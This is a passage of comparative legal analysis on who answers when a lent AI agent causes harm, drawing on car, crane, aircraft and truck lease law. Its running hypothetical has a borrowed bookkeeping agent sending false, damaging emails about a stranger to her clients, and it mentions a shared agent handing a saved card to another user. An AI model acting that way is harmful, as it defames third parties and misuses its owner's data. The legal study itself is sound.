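This rule is practical because the bank cannot know what Ana told Ben about stamps, while Ana chose Ben and can end the arrangement with a phone call. The same reasoning would support making an agent's owner answer for a borrower she selected, at least until she withdraws his access. But Regulation E divides a loss between a consumer and her own bank, who already have a relationship. It does not decide what either owes to a stranger like Carla, who cannot call anyone in advance to object to Ben.

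The regulation is also hard to apply to an agent. Suppose Ana stores her card details in the agent and Ben asks it to buy something. Ana did not give Ben the card, and he never sees the number. The agent is not a "person" under the regulation, which defines the word as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that Ana gave Ben a means of access to her account when she let him use the agent, and Ana could reply that she lent him a bookkeeping tool. If the bank is right, removing Ben from the agent's list of users might not be enough to protect her, because her protection under the regulation depends on notifying the bank.

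A consumer whose card details were stolen is in a stronger position, since she did not give them to anyone. A cardholder might be in a similar position if a shared agent retrieves her saved card from memory for another user, as happened in the earbuds experiment by Liu and colleagues. She may have agreed to share the agent, but she did not choose the buyer as Ana chose Ben.

### When the website objects

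The permission discussed so far comes from the account holder. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, concerns permission from the company that provides the account. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Although customers wanted this, Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers.

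In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial) that barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's authorisation. On this view, a customer who lets an agent act for her still cannot override the website's decision to keep it out.

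The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Facebook users had given another company access to their accounts, and the company kept using that access after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has ejected him, the friend's permission is not enough to let him return.

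Perplexity appealed to the same court, which put the injunction on hold later in March. The injunction was only a judgment about who was likely to win. Perplexity's supporters can also point out that a customer may ask a human assistant to shop with her login, and that software doing the same errand sees nothing on Amazon that she could not see herself. Amazon answers that it runs the computers and needs to know and control which automated systems use them.

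If the reasoning in the injunction holds, using a lent agent can require the website's permission as well as the owner's. Ana's consent would not make it lawful for Ben to use her agent on a website where she has an account if the website forbids agents, account sharing, or both. But Amazon sued the company that built the agent, not the customers who used it, so the case leaves open whether an owner or a borrower would share the liability. The case also concerns harm to the website itself, which can write terms, block an agent and send a warning letter. Carla could have done none of these before the emails went out.

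## How does vehicle law divide responsibility between keeper and driver?

A pedestrian hit by a borrowed car is in much the same position as Carla, in that she has no contract with the lender or the driver. After about a century of such cases, courts and legislatures still disagree about what the lender owes her. At common law the lender usually owes her nothing, while in New York he owes her whatever the driver owes. In Germany he may have to pay even if the driver did nothing wrong. French courts ask who had custody of the thing that caused the harm, which has proved hard to determine.

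### Lending a car to the wrong person

Under the common law developed by English and American judges, a car's owner is not liable just because someone drives it badly with his permission. A New York appeals court restated the rule in *Graham v. Dunkley* (2008). The owner is liable for a driver acting on his behalf, such as a shop's delivery driver, but not for a friend running her own errand.

Lending a car becomes careless if the owner should know that the borrower is a danger. The claim is then negligent entrustment. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 724. Negligent Entrustment of Motor Vehicle* (2025), a model instruction for juries, lists what the injured person must prove:

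1. The driver was negligent.
2. The defendant owned the vehicle, or possessed it with the owner's permission.
3. The defendant knew, or should have known, that the driver was incompetent or unfit to drive.
4. The defendant let the driver use the vehicle.
5. The driver's unfitness was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

Someone who borrows a car and lends it to another person can therefore be liable without owning it. By the same logic, a colleague who passes on access to an agent he did not build could also be liable.

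The main difficulty is proving what the lender knew. California's courts have held that lending a car to a drunk driver is not automatically negligent, and neither is selling one to somebody without a licence. A lender who knows that a driver has only a learner's permit must ask questions, and a jury then decides whether the lender was careless. Kansas seems to demand more proof from the injured person. In *Tran v. Nguyen* (2010), the Kansas Court of Appeals required proof that the owner knew about the driver's past conduct or characteristics and knew that the driver was incompetent or habitually careless.

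The lender is liable for his own negligence, not the driver's, and this principle extends beyond cars. *Negligent Entrustment*, a textbook chapter, quotes the general rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, it is negligent to let someone use a thing, or engage in an activity, under one's control if one should know that person is likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. An AI agent fits this wording fairly well.

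It is less clear what would make someone unfit to use an agent, since nobody needs a licence to give one instructions. Ana would probably have had to know something specific about Ben, such as that he had used an earlier agent to harass people who owed him money, but she knew nothing of the kind. Carla would do better to argue that Ana was careless about the agent itself, because she switched off the approval step and lent it to someone who might not have noticed. That would be ordinary negligence, like lending a car with bad brakes to an excellent driver. Much of the danger in a lent agent comes from how its owner set it up, rather than from the borrower's failings, which are the concern of negligent entrustment.

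### New York's rule for owners

New York's legislature decided in 1924 that the common law left too many accident victims without compensation. Its rule is now section 388 of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner*. An owner is liable for death, injury or property damage that results from the negligence of anyone using the vehicle with the owner's permission, "express or implied". This applies even if the trip has nothing to do with the owner's business.

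The injured person still has to show that the driver was negligent, but not that the owner was. The court in *Graham v. Dunkley* explained that the rule is meant to give the injured person a defendant who can pay. Owners' insurance policies must cover this liability, so in practice much of the money comes from insurers.

Fire engines, police cars and tractors used only for farming are exempt. So is a lender who holds a car as security for a loan while the borrower drives it. The lender may have a legal claim to the car but has no say in who drives it.

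Courts have also limited the rule. A driver who causes a crash cannot claim against the owner for the driver's own negligence, according to the New York Appellate Digest's report of a case brought by a dead driver's estate. The harm must also come from the use or operation of the vehicle. LexPlug's summary of *Levitt v. Peluso*, a 1995 case, describes a pedestrian who lost the sight of one eye when somebody threw an egg from a moving car. The owner could be liable only if the driving or the condition of the car was a cause of the injury, and it was not enough that someone threw the egg from the car. A comparable case for an agent might be a borrower who uses it to look up an address and then goes there to break a window.

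New York's rule helps a victim when a negligent driver can't pay, but it applies only if the driver was negligent. If a similar statute covered agents, Ana would owe Carla whatever Ben owed her, which may be nothing. Chasing invoices is an ordinary job for a bookkeeping agent, and Ben had no obvious reason to expect it to write to a stranger's clients. If he wasn't negligent, Ana would be liable only for her own negligence.

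### The German keeper

Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the keeper of a vehicle must pay for death, injury or property damage that occurs during its operation, even if nobody was at fault. Force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, is a defence. The Act normally caps the keeper's liability for one event at 5 million euros for death and injury and 1 million euros for property damage.

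The driver is also liable under section 18, up to the same limits, unless he proves that he was not at fault. A victim can therefore claim against both the keeper and the driver without proving that either was careless.

*Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* (Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) explains why German law makes a car's keeper liable for accidents. Running a car puts other people at risk. Society tolerates this because cars are useful, but in return the person who benefits must pay if an accident happens. German law applies the same idea to aircraft, railways, power plants and animals. The keeper must also buy insurance that covers himself, the driver and the holder of the legal title, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

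The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle on his own account, has the power to decide what happens to it, and usually pays its running costs. He need not hold legal title. If a bank keeps the title to a car until a loan is repaid, the customer who drives and maintains the car is its keeper. Someone who leases a car for three years and pays for its repairs is probably its keeper too, but a neighbour who borrows it for the weekend is not.

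The distinction between keeper and driver could also help with agents. A small firm that rents an agent for a year, connects its own accounts and decides who may use it looks like a keeper, even if the seller owns the software. Ben looks like the neighbour, because Ana paid for the agent, chose its settings and could end the loan at any time.

Under the Act, a person who takes a car without the keeper's knowledge and permission is liable in the keeper's place. The keeper is also liable if his own fault made the taking possible, for example because he left the key in the ignition. But a person whom the keeper employed to drive the vehicle, or to whom he handed it, does not become liable in his place.

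That exception matters for lending. A borrower who promises to go only to the shops and then drives to Hamburg has arguably used the car without permission. If this freed the keeper from liability, the victim's claim would depend on a conversation that she did not hear and that lender and borrower could both misremember to her disadvantage. The keeper chose the borrower and gave him the key. He also still pays for the car and can ask for it back, so the loan changes very little of what made him the keeper.

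In 1970, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided a case about a driver who disobeyed instructions. A businessman had sent his brother to fetch ten tonnes of coal. The job would have taken two trips with the lorry alone, so the brother hitched on a trailer, which the court assumed the businessman had expressly forbidden him to use. The trailer skidded into a car on a wet bend, severely injuring the car's owner.

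The businessman argued that his brother had gone on a "frolic of his own", a trip for which an employer or keeper is not liable. The court disagreed, because the businessman had wanted the journey, and its timing and route were as he intended. His brother had broken the order only to finish the job sooner. The court relied mainly on a general Civil Code rule about people who appoint others to do a task, so the decision is indirect authority on keepers, but its reasoning applies well to them. Suppose Ana had told Ben to let the agent write only to his own customers, and Ben had widened the task because that looked quicker. If a German court treated Ana as a keeper, it would be unlikely to release her from liability on that ground alone.

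### French custody, and the exploding cylinders

Under article 1242 of the French Civil Code, people are liable without fault for harm caused by things in their custody, or *garde*. The custodian is the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. In the leading case, *Franck* (1941), a thief had stolen Mr Franck's car and run a man over. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that Franck was not liable because he could no longer supervise the car. Since 1985 a separate statute has covered traffic accidents, so French courts now apply the custody test mostly to other things, such as ladders, lawnmowers and guns.

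Courts presume that the owner is the custodian, but he can try to prove that custody passed to someone else. Delebecque's law course, *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, notes that the Court of Cassation accepted in 1998 that a loan can transfer custody. But an owner who can still control how others use the thing generally keeps custody. In 2003 the court left custody with an owner who had entrusted his lawnmower to someone else.

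*La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas* (Denizot, 2026) goes further and argues that French courts recite the *Franck* test without really applying it. In one case, an eleven-year-old visiting his mother's friends found an air pistol in the cellar and hurt himself while the adults were upstairs. In another, a man bought a ladder for a woman, carried it to her home, climbed it to hang her curtains and fell. The courts held that the pistol's owner and the woman were still custodians, although she had never touched the ladder.

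Denizot thinks the results are easier to defend than the reasoning. Someone who buys a ladder creates a risk and can insure against it. Denizot quotes the jurist Geneviève Viney, who saw custody mainly as a way of deciding who should buy the insurance, and who would always have assigned custody to the owner to avoid litigation. Courts more readily find, however, that custody has passed to a professional, such as a jockey who trains someone else's horse. Denizot objects that this brings skill, and therefore fault, back into a rule that is supposed to ignore both.

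If Denizot is right, French owners are in nearly the same position as German keepers, except when a thief is involved. Ana would probably remain custodian even on the official test, because she could change the agent's settings or withdraw Ben's access at any time. However, an agent may not count as a "thing" at all. In 2016 the French government published a reform draft, which Dejean de La Batie (2016) translated in *Proposals Reforming French Civil Liability*. The draft kept the test of use, control and direction, and the presumption about owners, but confined the rule to "tangible things", and software would have had trouble qualifying. The draft did not become law.

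In the liquid oxygen cases, unlike in *Franck*, the danger was inside the thing itself. Cylinders of oxygen exploded during delivery and injured people. The carrier held the cylinders but could not open them or check how the gas company had filled them. In 1956 the Court of Cassation faulted the lower court for not asking whether the holder could supervise and control every element of the cylinders. In 1960 it upheld a ruling that the gas company was responsible.

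Scholars describe this as splitting custody in two. Whoever handles a thing has custody of its behaviour, and whoever made it has custody of its structure. Delebecque cites a 1975 ruling that applied the split to a bottle of fizzy water, and one from 2003 that refused to apply it to cigarettes. The split has become less important since 1998, when France adopted a special law on defective products. But a French book on AI from Editions ENI applies it to things with a "dynamism" of their own, so that the designer might answer for them instead of the owner or the final user.

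For a shared agent, behaviour corresponds roughly to use, meaning the task Ben gave it. Structure is harder to assign because the model came from the provider and the configuration from Ana. Both are part of the structure from Ben's position, but only the model is from Ana's. To apply faithfully, the French division would therefore need a third part for configuration, which the owner can change although she did not make the underlying product.

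It would also need a way to find out which part failed. If a cylinder explodes on a lorry, the driving probably didn't cause it. The cause of the false sentence about Carla is much harder to identify. The model might have invented it, Ana's standing instructions might have encouraged threats, or Ben might have worded his request badly. All three could easily have contributed, in which case the split doesn't settle how to divide the bill.

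### Why American rental companies are exempt

The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, bars states from holding a company that rents or leases out vehicles liable for harm during the rental just because it owns the vehicle. The law covers only owners in the business of renting or leasing vehicles, so it does not protect someone who lends a car to a friend. It also does not protect a company that was itself negligent or criminal.

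The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, recounted the history of the Graves Amendment in *Second Child v. Edge Auto, Inc.* (2026). Before the amendment, New York was one of only three states that made rental companies liable without limit for their customers' negligence. According to the congressional record, such lawsuits cost consumers more than $100 million a year, and higher insurance costs drove many small companies out of business. Representative Sam Graves objected that companies were liable "just because they own the car."

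In *Graham v. Dunkley*, a woman said she had been hurt in a collision in Queens with a leased car. She sued the company that held the lease, without alleging that it had been careless. The trial judge found the Graves Amendment unconstitutional, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in 2008 and dismissed her claim against the company. It suggested that New York could protect people like her in other ways, such as letting companies rent only to insured drivers or setting up a compensation fund.

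The 2026 case concerned what was left of New York's own rules. A company called Second Child rented a truck from Edge Auto, and a Second Child employee sideswiped another car with it. The rental contract required Second Child to insure itself and cover Edge Auto's losses. Second Child argued that Edge Auto still owed it primary insurance, which pays before the customer's own policy does. It had a good precedent in a 2001 decision, in which the same court read another section of New York's traffic law, section 370, as requiring rental companies to give their customers primary cover up to the legal minimum. That minimum is $25,000 for an injury and $10,000 for property damage.

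The court decided on 23 April, by four votes to three, that the Graves Amendment had overridden this duty. The majority reasoned that the duty had existed only because section 388 made rental companies liable for their customers, and that it made little sense to require insurance against a liability that federal law had abolished. Rental companies must still carry the minimum insurance and are liable for their own negligence, which in California can include renting a car to someone obviously unfit to drive. The court did not decide whether they must provide secondary cover, which pays when the customer has no insurance that will pay.

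Chief Judge Wilson, in dissent, pointed out that the Graves Amendment expressly preserves states' insurance requirements. A duty to insure up to $25,000 is much narrower than unlimited liability. He also recalled that Representative Jerry Nadler had warned in 2005 about companies renting to uninsured drivers and leaving innocent victims with "no recourse". The answer was that states would still set minimum insurance for rental cars. Wilson thought the majority's decision could leave some victims with no remedy.

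Rental companies should arguably face less liability than friends who lend their cars. A friend usually knows whether the borrower drinks or drives too fast, while a rental clerk sees only a licence and a credit card. Making rental companies liable for every customer also raises prices for customers who drive carefully. In *Graham v. Dunkley*, the court accepted that some companies had stopped leasing cars in states that imposed this liability, while others spread the cost of insurance over customers across the country.

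The German reasoning, by contrast, gives a stronger case for holding a rental company liable than a friend who lends a car, because the company makes money from exposing others to the risk. The company can also check licences, set prices by risk and insure a whole fleet, and it is the kind of solvent defendant that New York's legislature had in mind in 1924. It is hard to justify letting an injured pedestrian claim from the owner if the driver borrowed the car as a favour, but not if he rented it.

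For agents, the argument for an exemption is weaker still. A car rental company gives up much of its oversight and control when the customer drives away, but a seller who runs a leased agent on its own machines can monitor it, change it and switch it off throughout the lease. The Graves Amendment also operates alongside compulsory motor insurance, whereas people who set up AI agents generally do not have to insure them. An exemption copied from the Amendment would protect the businesses on Amazon's marketplace but not Ana, who charged nothing.

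If these rules applied to agents and covered Carla's kind of loss, they would produce the following results for compensation, leaving aside their effect on how carefully people behave.

| Rule | Ben's instruction was careless | Ben was careful but the agent went wrong | A stranger broke into the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | Ben pays; Ana pays only if she was careless too, for example in trusting Ben | Ana pays only if she was careless, for example about the settings | The stranger pays; Ana might, if she was careless |
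| New York, section 388 | Ben and Ana both pay | Neither pays under this rule | Ana does not pay under this rule, because she gave no permission |
| German keeper liability | Ben and Ana both pay | Ana pays; Ben pays too unless he proves he was careful | The stranger pays; Ana does too if her fault let him in |
| French custody | Ana probably pays as custodian; Ben pays for his own fault | Ana probably pays, or the provider if the structure failed | The stranger pays, as in *Franck* |
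| Graves Amendment, if Ana were a commercial lessor | Ben pays; Ana pays only if she was careless | Ana pays only if she was careless | Ana pays only if she was careless |

### Where a car stops being a good comparison

Carla would probably get nothing under New York's section 388 or Germany's section 7 as written, because she lost a contract. Both rules deal with death, injury and damage to property, which are the main harms cars cause. French custody is broader, since Delebecque notes that it covers every kind of damage in principle, but in French cases the thing that caused the damage has usually been a physical object.

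A car also does not interpret instructions. If a driver turns the wheel left and hits a cyclist, the driver chose that turn. Ben gave his agent a goal and left it to work out the steps, so he may have neither chosen nor foreseen the harmful one. Rules that depend on the driver's fault therefore work badly for agents, and the German keeper's liability looks more useful because it does not require the driver to be at fault.

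Automated cars have already tested this to some extent. When Germany amended its law for them in 2017, it kept the keeper strictly liable and still treated the human as the driver, even while the system steers. It also doubled the limits on compensation for accidents that happen in automated mode. The victim's claim therefore remained fairly well protected. Pütz and colleagues were less sure who would ultimately bear the cost. The keeper's insurer is supposed to recover its money from the manufacturer if the system was defective, but insurers may lack the engineering knowledge to prove a defect. They may also be reluctant to try, since moving accident costs to manufacturers would shrink the market for motor insurance. An agent's owner might have the same trouble recovering money from a provider.

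Vehicle law can focus on whoever was driving at the time because earlier drivers normally leave nothing behind that matters. An agent with a shared memory, however, may still be acting on what an earlier borrower told it. In French terms, what was once behaviour has become part of the structure, and neither the current user nor the provider put it there. The keeper's liability would give Carla someone to sue, but it would not help Ana show that the earlier borrower was careless when he told the agent how he liked his letters written.

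Finally, a car has one driver at a time, and laws that make a vehicle's owner name the driver rely on this. An agent in a team channel, however, may be following instructions from five people at once. The nearest French case involves a group of minors who smoked together, threw their cigarettes on the ground and started a fire. In 1984 the Court of Cassation treated them as joint custodians of the cigarettes. Joint custody suits people doing the same thing in the same place, but it would be harsh on a team member who asked the agent for a meeting summary while a colleague had it chase debts.

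German law's rule for trailers is a more promising model. If a car tows a trailer that belongs to someone else, the keepers of both are jointly liable to the victim. Between the two keepers, the keeper of the towing vehicle normally bears the whole loss, unless the trailer made the combination more dangerous than the towing vehicle alone. An agent that runs on Ana's configuration and Ben's mailbox is a similar combination. Carla could claim from either Ana or Ben. To divide the loss between themselves, they would need a rule for deciding whether the configuration or the mailbox counts as the trailer, and they could argue about which was more dangerous.

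## When a worker or machine is hired out, who answers for the harm?

An AI agent that works out its own steps is more like a crane hired with a driver than a borrowed car, because the crane's driver makes his own decisions. When such a driver hurts someone, English and American courts have usually made the firm that supplied him pay, even though he was doing a job for the hirer at the time.

### The crane driver in Liverpool

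The Mersey Docks and Harbour Board hired out mobile cranes with their drivers. Coggins & Griffith, a firm of stevedores (contractors who load and unload ships), hired one to load a ship at North Sandon Dock in Liverpool. The driver worked the crane carelessly and injured a man named McFarlane, who was checking the cargo for another company.

*Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (Liverpool), Ltd* (1945), in Lloyd's Law Reports, quotes the Board's regulations, under which drivers "shall be the servants of the applicants", meaning employees of whoever hired the crane. But the Board paid the driver's wages, and only the Board could dismiss him. The stevedores who hired the crane directed the loading.

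The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Board liable, as two lower courts had. Its decision in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, reported in 1947, puts a heavy burden on an employer who lends out a worker and wants the hirer to pay for the worker's mistakes. The employer must show that the hirer had the right to control how the worker did the careless act. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift and where to put it, but not how to operate the crane, and the way he operated it hurt McFarlane.

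A hirer's right to control how the work is done counts even if the hirer never uses it. Courts also look at who pays the worker and who can dismiss him, and an employer cannot transfer a worker to someone else without the worker's consent. All of this helps a court decide whose job it was to prevent the careless act.

The Board was liable despite the clause about servants. Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, a summary for personnel departments, explains that a contract between the employer and the hirer cannot affect what either owes the injured person. Brightmine adds that the hirer would be liable if the negligence lay in how the hirer used the crane. For instance, if the stevedores had told the driver to swing a load over a crowded gangway, they might have had to pay.

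In a 2012 judgment about abuse at a Catholic school, the UK Supreme Court remarked that the *Mersey Docks* test made it almost impossible to shift liability to a hirer, and that the House of Lords may have intended this. But hirers are sometimes held liable. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held a nightclub alone liable for an assault by a doorman whom a security company had supplied. This mattered to the victim because the security company was insolvent and its insurers had refused to pay.

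### The winchman and the whistle

The U.S. Supreme Court had dealt with a similar accident in *The Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909). Anderson, who worked for a stevedore named Torrence, was loading cases of oil into the hold of the *Susquehanna* when a load came down on him without warning. Standard Oil owned the dock and its steam winch, and employed the winch operator. Torrence paid Standard Oil $1.50 a thousand for the hoisting.

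The winchman worked on the dock, about fifty feet from the hatch, and could not tell from there when to raise or lower a load. He relied on one of Torrence's men, who stood on deck and blew a whistle. This time he lowered the load before he heard the signal.

Standard Oil argued that the winchman had temporarily become Torrence's servant. That would have made him Anderson's fellow worker. At the time, an employee generally could not recover damages from his employer for a fellow worker's carelessness, so Anderson might have received nothing from either company.

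The Court asked whose work the winchman was doing, which usually depends on who has the power to direct him in it. Standard Oil had preferred to do the hoisting itself, for a price, rather than give Torrence a winch and a man to use as he liked. Torrence's man on deck gave the winchman information rather than orders, so the winchman cooperated with Torrence by following the whistle but did not become his subordinate.

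The Court contrasted this with an English case, *Murray v. Currie*, in which a shipowner let a stevedore use his crew to unload the ship. The stevedore chose which sailors to use, gave them their tasks and supervised them. When one of them ran a winch carelessly, the shipowner was not liable, because the sailor was doing the stevedore's work.

The distinction between information and orders would be useful when an agent works in a team channel. Suppose a bookkeeper tells the agent to chase unpaid bills, and the agent asks a colleague whether a customer has paid. The colleague wrongly says she hasn't. He may have been careless, and his reply changed what the agent did next, but he gave it no task. A court that followed *Standard Oil* would have little reason to treat him as if he had put the agent to work.

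### One mistake, two employers

For about 180 years, English courts assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for any one act. A case that began with a factory flood ended this assumption, as the law firm Pinsent Masons described in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Limited v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Limited* (2006).

Viasystems hired a contractor to install air conditioning in its factory. The contractor subcontracted the ducting to a second firm, which brought in fitters and fitters' mates from a third. One of the mates, Darren Strang, took a short cut by crawling through a section of duct. The duct gave way and broke part of the sprinkler system, and water poured into the factory.

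The fitter he was helping, who came from the third firm, and a foreman working for the second were both on site and could have stopped him. The trial judge held only the third firm liable, but in 2005 the Court of Appeal held both firms liable and made each bear half the loss.

Lord Justice May reached this result by asking who had control. The fitter and the foreman were both entitled, and in theory obliged, to tell Strang not to crawl through the duct. Lord Justice Rix asked more broadly whether Strang was so much a part of both businesses that both should justly answer for him.

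In 2012, the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach. It saw no reason to apply the strict *Mersey Docks* test when a victim wants to hold two organisations liable, since a court can examine each one's relationship with the wrongdoer separately. The wrongdoers in that case were brothers of a Catholic teaching order. Other bodies employed them and managed the school, but the court held the order vicariously liable as well.

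The court in *Viasystems* split the loss equally because both firms were only vicariously liable. An English court normally divides a loss according to how far each party caused the harm and how much each was to blame. Neither firm had done anything wrong itself, and each was liable only for what Strang did, so there was no difference in blame to measure. May thought that two employers would not often have equal control, and that a court was most unlikely to need dual vicarious liability if one of them was personally at fault.

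This limits how far the case applies to Ana and Ben. If a court treated the agent as a worker for both of them, and neither had been careless, they would each pay half of Carla's 10,000. But if Ana was careless to switch off the approval step, she would be liable for her own mistake, and the court would have grounds to make her pay more than half.

### Machines with and without a crew

Anyone who hires out a machine can send it with or without people to run it. In aviation, a "wet" lease includes at least one crew member, and a "dry" lease covers only the aircraft. According to *Truth in Leasing* (2016), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the lessor normally keeps operational control in a wet lease, and the lessee normally has it in a dry one. Operational control means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. Whoever has it must make sure the aircraft is airworthy,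 the crew is qualified and the flight complies with the rules.

Some companies misuse this distinction. In what the FAA calls a sham dry lease, a company leases out an aircraft supposedly without a crew, then flies and services it anyway. The company avoids the stricter safety rules for charter flights, and a customer who thought she was buying a flight may find that she has become the legal operator of an aeroplane. The FAA advises customers to ignore the name of the lease and ask practical questions:

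- who assigns the crew and decides whether a flight goes ahead;
- whom the pilots work for;
- who maintains the aircraft, and who decides when;
- who checks before departure that everything complies with the rules;
- who pays directly for fuel, maintenance and airport fees.

Shipping law makes a similar distinction. Under a bareboat or demise charter, the customer takes full possession and control of the ship for a period, and the master and crew work for the customer. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Reed v. The Yaka* (1963) that the law treats such a customer as the owner for most purposes. Under a time charter, the customer pays to use the ship for a period, but the owner keeps command of it. In *Leary v. United States* (1871), the Court regarded this kind of customer as only buying a service, so the owner's duties stay the same.

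A shipowner who hires out a ship and wants to escape liability must prove that he handed over complete control of it. In *Guzman v. Pichirilo* (1962), a longshoreman was unloading the *Carib* in Puerto Rico when a shackle broke and a boom fell on him. The owner said he had handed the ship over completely to the longshoreman's employer for $200 a month. A director of that company testified that it paid for the seamen, food and repairs. But the captain testified that he worked for the owner, and the trial judge did not believe the director. The Supreme Court let the $30,000 award against the owner and the ship stand.

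The Court said the owner had a heavy burden to prove a complete handover, because judges are reluctant to find one if the facts fit a lesser arrangement. Who employed the captain was not decisive, since an owner can hand over a ship together with its captain, provided the captain takes the charterer's orders during the charter. The Court left open whether a complete handover would have freed the owner from liability.

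A seller who runs an agent on its own servers, chooses the model and installs the updates offers something like a wet lease. A customer who gets his own copy and can change it freely is closer to a bareboat charterer. But if that copy depends on a model that runs on a provider's servers, the provider still supplies part of the crew, the part that decides what to do next. The customer takes over everything only if he runs a downloadable model on his own machines.

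The counterpart of a sham lease would be a contract that calls the customer the agent's operator while the seller keeps the logs and settings to itself. Asking questions like the FAA's would quickly reveal this: who can change the agent's instructions, who sees what it sends, and who can stop it halfway through a task? Ana could change the instructions and stop the agent, but Ben could do neither unless she gave him more than permission to chat, so her loan to him looks much more like a time charter than a bareboat charter.

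### Settling responsibility at the handover

American regulators have tried to prevent some of these disputes by requiring the parties to settle responsibility in writing before the machine moves. For aircraft over 12,500 pounds, this requirement is in section 91.23 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Truth-in-leasing clause requirement in leases and conditional sales contracts*).

An aircraft lease must end with a paragraph in large print, just above the signatures. This paragraph must name the person responsible for operational control, include that person's signature, and certify that the parties understand their responsibilities. The lessee normally has to mail a copy of the lease to the FAA within 24 hours, keep another on board, and notify the local FAA office at least 48 hours before the first flight. Leases to airlines and other operators that already hold certain FAA certificates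 are exempt.

The signed paragraph gives the FAA someone to hold to the safety rules, and it may alert a customer who didn't realize she was about to become an operator. It would do less for a farmer whose barn the aircraft hits, because the FAA keeps its copy of the lease confidential unless the parties have formally recorded it. The signature also doesn't always settle who had control, since the FAA looks at who actually ran the flights as well.

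For leased trucks, regulators chose the responsible party themselves. A licensed carrier that is short of vehicles often leases a truck from its owner, who may also supply the driver. *Lease requirements*, section 376.12 of the federal transport regulations (eCFR), requires the lease to give the carrier "exclusive possession, control, and use" of the truck and complete responsibility for its operation. The lease must also state the carrier's legal duty to carry insurance that protects the public.

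This is the opposite of *Mersey Docks*, where the firm that sent the driver had to pay. American trucking carriers needed a licence for each route, and some leased vehicles as a cover for letting others use their licences. Safety rules were hard to enforce, and it was hard to tell who was responsible after an accident. So from the 1950s regulators put responsibility on the licensed carrier that hired the vehicle, which they already knew and supervised. The rule leaves open whether the driver counts as that carrier's employee for other purposes.

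In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Crane v. Penske Transportation Management* that responsibility can also pass up a chain of companies. A manufacturer had hired Penske to move its goods. Penske passed the job to a second carrier, Liberty Lane, which passed it to a third, OK Trans. OK Trans supplied the truck and hired the driver, Satnam Singh Lehal. On the way to Laredo, Texas, Lehal's truck jackknifed into oncoming traffic and killed Lyndon Meyer.

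The trial court held that Penske could not be vicariously liable because it had no agreement with OK Trans. The appeals court disagreed, holding that Penske's arrangement with Liberty Lane required Penske to take responsibility for the truck, whether or not the two companies had completed the proper paperwork. Both courts assumed for the purposes of the appeal that Penske was acting as a carrier. Meyer's family must still prove the rest of the case, including that Lehal was negligent.

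Work can pass between AI agents in much the same way. If a company promises to process a client's invoices and its agent hands part of the job to another firm's agent, the reasoning in *Crane* would support a claim against the company that made the promise. But the trucking rule depends on licences and compulsory insurance, and neither generally exists for AI agents.

Both regulations also apply only to paid leases, so an equivalent for agents would not cover a free loan like Ana's. In practice it might also miss some paid leases, since people whose provider forbids leasing out access are unlikely to file a copy of the lease with a regulator.

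### What an indemnity can do

Leases, like providers' terms, often contain an indemnity. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how such indemnities fit with the trucking rules in *Transamerican Freight Lines, Inc. v. Brada Miller Freight Systems, Inc.* (1975).

Brada Miller had leased a truck and driver to Transamerican for a trip from Detroit to Kansas City. Transamerican took responsibility towards the public and put its own name on the truck's door. Brada Miller promised to reimburse it for any losses caused by the negligence of Brada Miller's employees. On the way, the truck collided with a car and injured the car's driver, Sandra Wear, who sued both companies. Transamerican settled with her for $80,000, then asked Brada Miller for the money.

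Two lower courts refused to enforce the promise. In their view, the rules made Transamerican responsible so that it would supervise borrowed drivers properly, and it would not really be responsible if someone else paid for its failures. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the indemnity affected only the relationship between the two companies and that the lease stated it did not limit Transamerican's liability to the public. Wear had received her settlement from Transamerican, as the rules were meant to ensure. The Court also thought the public might be safer if the careless company bore the final cost.

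Wear had not agreed to the indemnity, so it could not take away her claim. The Dock Board's clause failed against McFarlane for the same reason.

An indemnity also protects its holder only as far as the person who gave it can pay. Suppose Ben had promised to cover any loss that his use of the agent caused Ana. If Carla had a good claim against Ana, she could collect the whole 10,000 from her without waiting for Ana and Ben to settle their dispute. Ana would then have to recover the money from Ben, and if he were bankrupt, she would bear the loss.

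### Can software have an employer?

In all these cases about lent workers, the victim could identify a careless human being. The winchman was liable for his own carelessness, and Standard Oil was liable as well. An AI agent has no liability of its own for an employer to share. If neither Ana nor Ben was careless, Carla has no claim under ordinary vicarious liability, although she would probably have had one if a human bookkeeper had sent the same false emails in the course of his job.

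The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool, even if nobody expected the fault. On this view, an AI agent is no more an employee than a crane is, so the question of who employs it does not arise.

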